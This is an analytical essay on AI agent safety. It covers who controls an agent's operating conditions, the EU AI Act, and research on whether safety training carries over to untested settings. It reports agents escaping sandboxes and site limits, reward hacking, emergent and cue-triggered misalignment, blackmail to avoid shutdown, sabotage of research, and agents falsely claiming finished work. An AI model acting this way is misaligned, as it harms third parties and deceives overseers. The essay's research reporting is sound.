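Developers also can't approve harnesses they never see. Customers who buy API access write their own prompts, connect their own tools and decide when a run stops. Anthropic's rules for outside testers do not apply to customers who use its safeguarded models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Aikido in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in a harness called OpenClaw, bypassed a simulated gym's booking window in nine of ten runs. With only ten runs, the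 true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, but the behavior is not rare in that configuration. The gym could have enforced its booking window properly, as a real one should, but an agent that can use any website will still meet many businesses that never expected a customer to look for gaps in their software.

Publishing a model's weights removes almost all of the developer's control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a system prompt, a monitor or limits on its tools, and can train it further. The developer can't recall the copies when it discovers a problem. A company that runs a downloaded model can still strictly control the operating conditions of its own copy, and it has the advantage that nobody else can update the weights without its knowledge. However, nobody can require other people who download the model to control those conditions.

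The most serious difficulty is that some agents act outside their limits. Engineers in a tablet factory can treat leaks as accidents because the tablets don't seek out weaknesses in the controls. But an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task may find a weakness that random faults would never have exposed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Because the cases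 are examples, they don't show how often such actions happen.

Anthropic responded by restricting the operating conditions. It cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says that access will stay off until Anthropic is confident it can monitor and control its agents, and that the company considers its alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. These are among the main skills customers want from an agent, and customers who need them can't switch off the internet as Anthropic did.

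Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. In the AISI tests where Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. For the separate incidents caused by the open connection, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

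Anthropic believes the behavior in those misconfigured tests is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is less reassuring about the cases in the October report, such as the false police tip, which came from example tasks on ordinary web pages.

A newer model may be better at staying inside its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Suppose a company tests two models in a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened by leaving gaps an agent could use. The older model uses a gap in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 3%. If the newer model is also quicker to suspect that it is being tested, its rate in real work could be higher than 3%.

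These percentages apply to jobs that involve a gap like the ones in the test, and a company can reduce the number of gaps. If its agents do 10,000 jobs a day and 1% of those jobs involve a gap, it should expect about 40 departures a day with the older model and three with the newer one. Closing nine in ten of the gaps would reduce these to about four a day and one every three days, so the controls help even with the newer model.

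Anthropic admitted after the summer incidents that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Adding layers helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because the layers can fail together. A sandbox and a monitor can do so, like two versions of a flight-control program, because an unusual method of escape may also be one that the monitor has never encountered. Blocking a forbidden call doesn't stop an agent from attempting others, and the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face could share what they learned, so a gap found by one could be used by all.

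### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about safety cannot be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link may be ordinary office mail or the start of a fraud, depending on the page it links to. The model writing the email has no access to that page, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails.

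Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist would ask are general questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also argue that testers should find out what new attacks a model makes possible, so that others can prepare, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since it always can.

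The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and the essay says the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to flaws in how a model pursues a task. The essay also makes exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and it doesn't call work on models useless. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Because the essay already allows exceptions, the two papers disagree less than their titles imply.

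Agents weaken the argument a little, because they often see more context than a chatbot did in 2024. An agent that builds the fake login page and also sends the email has enough information to recognize the fraud. But an attacker could split the two jobs between separate agents so that neither would see the whole scheme. A deployer has a similar problem when the harm depends on who has authority to order an action.

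The evidence suggests that unintended actions depend on both the model and its operating conditions. Anthropic deliberately trained one model in environments where it could cheat, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models it tested misbehaved as much, so the choice of model clearly matters. But the same model can also behave very differently when only the harness changes. A safety result therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, and it supports conclusions about the model alone only to the extent that it holds in other configurations.

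*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. *Downstream* safety assesses a system in its context of use, as engineers do when they assess a self-driving car for particular roads and weather. *Upstream* safety covers problems that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A tendency to leave a sandbox is an upstream problem that carries over into every set of operating conditions defined downstream.

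A more extreme view is that good design can make the model almost irrelevant. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes hypothetical software that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. The view holds for that system because both outputs are harmless. If the outputs were "contains nuts" and "no nuts", a wrong answer could kill somebody. A short list of outputs limits what an agent can do, but it guarantees safety only if every item on the list is acceptable in every case. The claims agent, for example, can still pay the wrong person even though it can't email a stranger or delete a database.

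### Who can control what

Responsibility for an AI agent's operating conditions is split among the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a product with it, and the user who gives it work.

| Party | What it can control | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards on its own service, who gets access, when it retires a version | Customers' harnesses, downloaded copies of the weights |
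| Deployer | System prompt, tools, permissions, spending caps, run length, monitoring | How the model was trained, what users and websites send |
| User | The request, the files supplied, which actions to approve | Hidden instructions in those files, most of the harness |

The deployer controls most of the operating envelope, but it may be a small company with no one who can design a test. The developer has the researchers and testing equipment, but usually can't see what a customer's payments tool does. To divide the work, the developer could publish the conditions under which it tested the model, including the harness and budget, and the deployer could then test whatever it had changed. When someone runs a coding agent on a personal laptop, the deployer and user are the same person, and the envelope may consist only of that person approving the agent's actions several hundred times a day.

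### Purposes and models in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains both approaches. For systems it classifies as high-risk, the law starts from an *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would. The provider must manage the risks of the intended purpose and of misuse it can reasonably foresee, test the system against that purpose, and supply instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight.

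This part of the law resembles a drug factory's design space. A provider can plan certain changes in advance and have the first assessment cover them. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose can require a new assessment. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. An employer that asks a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for evidence it has no means of producing.

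The Act treats general-purpose models separately because they have no single purpose. Their developers have to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize such thresholds as arbitrary because the amount of computing used in training does not indicate where a model will operate.

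The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties that the European Commission published in July 2025, does take the conditions of use into account. Under the Code, developers of the riskiest models should evaluate them with harnesses and tools equivalent to those in their expected use, and make a serious effort to bring out the models' full abilities. They should also update their assessment when new tools or further training materially change what a model can do. This resembles OpenAI's advice, but the Code covers propensities as well as capabilities.

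The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The high-risk duties were always due to start later, in August 2026 for most systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These are the rules that most resemble an operating envelope, and they depend on a provider being able to state what its system is for. That is easy for the claims agent, but the purpose of a general coding agent with internet access is close to "anything a person can do with a computer", which no test could cover.

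## Can training make good behavior hold in settings never tested?

Training on principles and reasons has improved agents' behavior in situations quite unlike the training examples. But models that pass ordinary safety tests can still misbehave when a prompt resembles something from their training. Researchers can't yet predict where an improvement will carry over.

The shop can't control what customers write, so it wants an agent that is honest and careful whatever it reads. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. Ideally, training would give a model stable dispositions that produce acceptable behavior in any harness, with any tools, on any task it is likely to meet. Evidence about those dispositions would then support predictions about untested settings. The behavior could still vary between settings. An honest agent might write a friendly message to a customer and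 a terse note in a log, but it wouldn't claim in either to have checked a serial number that it hadn't.

The claim that training can make good behavior hold in untested settings gains support if training in one setting reduces misbehavior in another with a different format, tools and incentives to misbehave, and if the improvement survives later training. Evidence that good behavior depends on an irrelevant detail, such as the agent's name or the layout of its answer, would weaken it. Newer models show tentative signs of being less sensitive to their harness, which slightly supports the claim.

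A rough measure of how well training carries over to a new setting is the percentage drop in misbehavior there divided by the percentage drop in the training setting. If training in chat cuts the rate of a misbehavior from 20% to 2% in chat (a 90% drop) and from 10% to 5.5% in agent tasks (a 45% drop), then by this measure half of the improvement carries over.

### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

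In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a case in which little good behavior carried over to new settings. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, to train models on programming tasks whose scoring had loopholes. The models learned to *reward hack*, or earn the score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before any test could run. They also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and fake agreement with their training. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

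The team then gave the models conventional safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in tests of agents. A developer that tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

Three remedies worked: preventing the models from reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting loopholes is acceptable in this exercise. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer counts as disobedience. This seems to weaken a link between cheating and malice that the model learned from its original training text. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started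 using it to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the problem and this remedy in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat scored higher on tests of misalignment, such as whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct or use blackmail to block a monitoring system. Models that never learned to cheat showed no increase. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never cheated.

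The effect does not always appear. An earlier replication that Jose and Stastny cite found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and in other experiments open models learned to cheat frequently but did not misbehave in unrelated ways. Nobody has established which features of a model or its training determine whether the effect appears.

### Good behavior that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues showed how training can hide misbehavior from standard tests. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

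A shop that sells fish kettles could easily miss this. If one message in 1,000 mentions fish and the agent misbehaves in 5% of those, it misbehaves in 1 of every 20,000 messages overall. A random test of 3,000 messages would have about a 14% chance of including at least one bad reply. A tester who knew about the recipes could write a few hundred questions about fish, but one who didn't would have no reason to try fish before any other subject.

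The requested answer format can also cue misaligned behavior. After training on a mixture of ordinary chats and code with hidden security flaws, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. When the system prompt told it to format its answers to questions unrelated to programming as Python text, the rate was 22% for a mixture with 20% flawed code and 25% for one with 90%.

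Even an inoculation prompt can create triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the flawed code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. Without a system prompt, the trained model behaved much better than one trained without inoculation, but some harmless prompts brought the misalignment back, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. An especially strong trigger was a prompt about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, which nearly matched the words xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. That prompt did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so a deployer can't judge how risky a system prompt is just by reading it.

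These were small experiments with artificial data, and more realistic training weakened the effect. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning, the exact inoculation prompt still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, down from 21.6%, but similar and opposite prompts caused none. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect in another model. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chats after the flawed code, its misalignment rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

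### Teaching the reasons

The strongest evidence that good behavior can carry over to untested settings comes from Anthropic. In 2025, the company found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failures mainly to gaps in its safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

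Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 | 3% |
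| A larger set of those replies | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect by itself. Examples that also explained the action worked much better. The model even learned to behave better as an agent from conversations in which it used no tools and faced no dilemma itself. In these conversations, it only advised a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight.

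The improvement depended on a step before training, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Training on conversations in the same format without that step gave a misalignment rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Rewriting probably improved the replies in several ways, so the experiment can't show that the reasons alone made the difference. The advice and the tests also both concern the temptation to break rules for a good cause. The result is therefore strong evidence that behavior can carry over from chat to tools, but weaker evidence that it can carry over to unrelated kinds of problem.

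Training directly on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit, while training on the advice data gave the best overall result in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Narrow training can therefore make a test less informative, because it improves the score while most of the problem remains.

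Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material was designed around the test scenarios. In a separate experiment, adding tool definitions to ordinary safety chats made scores on the scenarios improve somewhat faster, although the tools were of no use in those chats.

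Two other findings suggest that the good behavior is partly tied to the Claude character and doesn't extend to every role the model plays. Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about its own. This matters to the shop because it would probably give its agent a different name.

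Anthropic doesn't present these methods as a complete solution. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect them to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards that. Even after progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic's later work found harmful behavior by agents in other simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

### Can a model hold a principle without following it?

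A set of examples usually fits more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one set, the reason was that the model valued affordable things, and in the other, that it valued American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats about preferring, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to choose cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions, a difference that a tester couldn't have predicted from the cheese chats alone.

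The same method worked in scenarios where an agent learns that it may be replaced. The models were trained on documents about why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, then on short example conversations without tools. This cut the average misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on example conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, this simpler method matched the combined method in Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of training needed.

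Jose and Stastny found a case where this approach backfired. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behavior. The model adopted this view, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. When it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents, although inoculation should have kept the harm small. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them.

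Documents did steer the model when they created a new association. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating an association is easier than breaking an existing one, such as the one between cheating and malice. They tested only one model and one training environment, and the documents were a tiny amount of text compared with the model's original training data. But the experiment is good evidence that a model's sincere-sounding account of its principles can be a poor predictor of its behavior after further training.

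Whether the benefits of such training last is also disputed. According to Jose and Stastny, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the benefits often disappeared in more realistic tests or after later training in reasoning. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits persisted after reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's later training also targeted harmlessness, which makes the benefits easier to preserve than training that rewards only task success.

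### Rules or judgment

Developers have to decide whether to teach a model detailed rules or the values behind them. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, toward values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: doing what people actually intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance but keeps firm safety boundaries.

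Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He says the five values are still rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.

One new rule is meant to keep a model's behavior from depending on the setting. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Claude Mythos 5 might have caused less trouble in AISI's cybersecurity evaluation if it had followed such a rule, because it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

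A published rule only states what the developer wants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles, but it will need to test whether those methods work.

In an experiment, Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Explanations therefore seem to help, but the experiment doesn't support giving up detailed rules.

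Rules also make some predictions easier. If the shop's agent must pass every claim above $50 to a clerk, anyone can predict what it should do with a $60 claim and check whether it did. An agent told to use its judgment may handle an unusual claim more sensibly, but the manager has to know a lot more about the agent to predict its decision.

### A mixture of motives

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, describes a gap between models' good scores and their behavior on hard work. The author, who mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, found that the models often skipped difficult parts of a task, said they had finished and played down problems. This happened mainly in large tasks that were hard to check. In some groups of very hard tasks, the models cheated well over half the time.

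On this account, the models tend to pursue the appearance of success, though not as a single deliberate goal. Much of this behavior comes from a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training", combined with rationalization. For example, the author suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might visibly fail.

These are mostly one researcher's impressions of two models, without systematic counts. The researcher used the models on unusually difficult tasks and notes that some failures may reflect a lack of ability. The explanation in terms of motives is also a guess based on the models' behavior. It fits evidence from controlled experiments that small cues can switch misbehavior on and off, but those experiments used deliberately harmful training data.

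An agent with several motives would be harder to predict in new settings than an agent with a single aim. Suppose training has taught the shop's agent to be honest, to close claims quickly and to avoid visible errors. On a simple claim that someone will check, all three motives lead to the same action. On day five of the kettle job, the agent finds that it paid 40 claims without checking their serial numbers. Honesty is a reason to report this, while the other two motives are reasons to move on, and nobody can tell from the earlier claims whether honesty is the stronger motive.

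If the agent's only aim were to look successful, the shop could expect trouble wherever looking successful differs from doing the job well. With a mixture, trouble might appear in only some of those cases, so the shop would have to test each kind of conflict. One advantage of a mixture is that an agent without a coherent hidden aim is less likely to behave well in every test while planning to behave badly later. Redwood's author worries that more capable models trained for longer could develop such an aim.

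Asking a model whether it followed all the instructions may be the easiest check. When the author asked Opus 4.5 this, it typically admitted that it hadn't finished. The model could therefore look honest in a test that ends with this question but dishonest in a run where nobody asks.

The author also forecast about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But the author thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. If the author is right, behavior will improve fastest where developers can measure it, and test scores will overstate the improvement elsewhere.

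### Looking inside the network

A model's weights are the same in every setting, so if researchers could read its dispositions directly from them, they wouldn't need to worry about whether a test resembled real use. Current methods mostly measure *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular prompt, so the measurements change with the setting.

Dubiński and colleagues cite work that identified "misaligned persona" features, which are patterns of activation inside a model that govern emergent misalignment. They also cite evidence that models represent broad and narrow misalignment differently, so a monitor built to detect the broad kind might miss the narrow one. It might also detect nothing until the right cue appears, just as the model trained on fish recipes gave only harmless answers to ordinary questions.

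The parts of a network that respond to a trigger may be hard to distinguish from the rest. In models trained to switch languages when a trigger appeared in the input, the components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the output language. Someone inspecting such a model for an extra component might therefore not find one.

An internal signal can also be present without controlling what the model does. In the refusal experiments, the harm signal was still present in models with tools, but they refused far fewer harmful requests. Earlier research found that beliefs implanted through documents often look like genuine knowledge inside the network. Jose and Stastny judged their model's implanted belief only by its behavior, so they can't say whether it looked genuine inside, but their result is a reason not to treat such a resemblance as proof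 that a belief will guide later learning.

Internal evidence would be more convincing if it predicted something that behavior alone did not. Researchers could measure a feature in chat, use it to forecast how often each of ten models would misbehave as an agent, and only then run the agents. If these forecasts repeatedly beat ones based on the chat scores, developers could use the feature to learn something about behavior beyond the original setting. In the experiments described here, researchers explained or altered behavior in settings they also tested. This is a useful first step, but they have not yet made forecasts of this kind.

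### Every test has a setting

A test can directly show that good behavior carries over only to the setting tested. For example, if researchers train a model to behave well in chat and it also behaves well when tested in an email system, they have shown that the behavior carried over to that email system. To predict from this result how the model will behave in a payments system, they need a further reason to think the two systems are alike in the ways that affect the model's behavior.

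Repeating the same tests gives little reason to expect good behavior in untested settings. Suppose a model passes three scenarios, each repeated a million times. The tests measure its failure rate in those scenarios very precisely, but they cover only three settings. If those were a random sample of all settings and the model behaved acceptably in each, it could still fail in up to 63% of settings, by the same arithmetic as for three batches of tablets. The bound falls to about 14% with 20 settings and below 1% with about 300.

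Even these bounds are optimistic, because nobody can draw a random sample from settings that don't exist yet. Researchers choose scenarios they can think of and build, and developers may adjust training until the model passes them. A harness released next year might add a kind of memory or a way for agents to cooperate that none of the 300 settings included.

Any reason to expect good behavior in untested settings would have to come from an understanding of how training produces behavior. Kutasov and colleagues offer the beginnings of one. They think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned about how AIs behave from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction. This would explain why giving the AI a different name made sabotage more likely and why stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail. It also suggests looking for failures in settings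 that resemble a familiar story about a dangerous AI and share little with the safety training. It is much less useful for predicting how an AI will handle a routine refund claim on day five, where the temptation is only to leave an awkward mistake out of the report.
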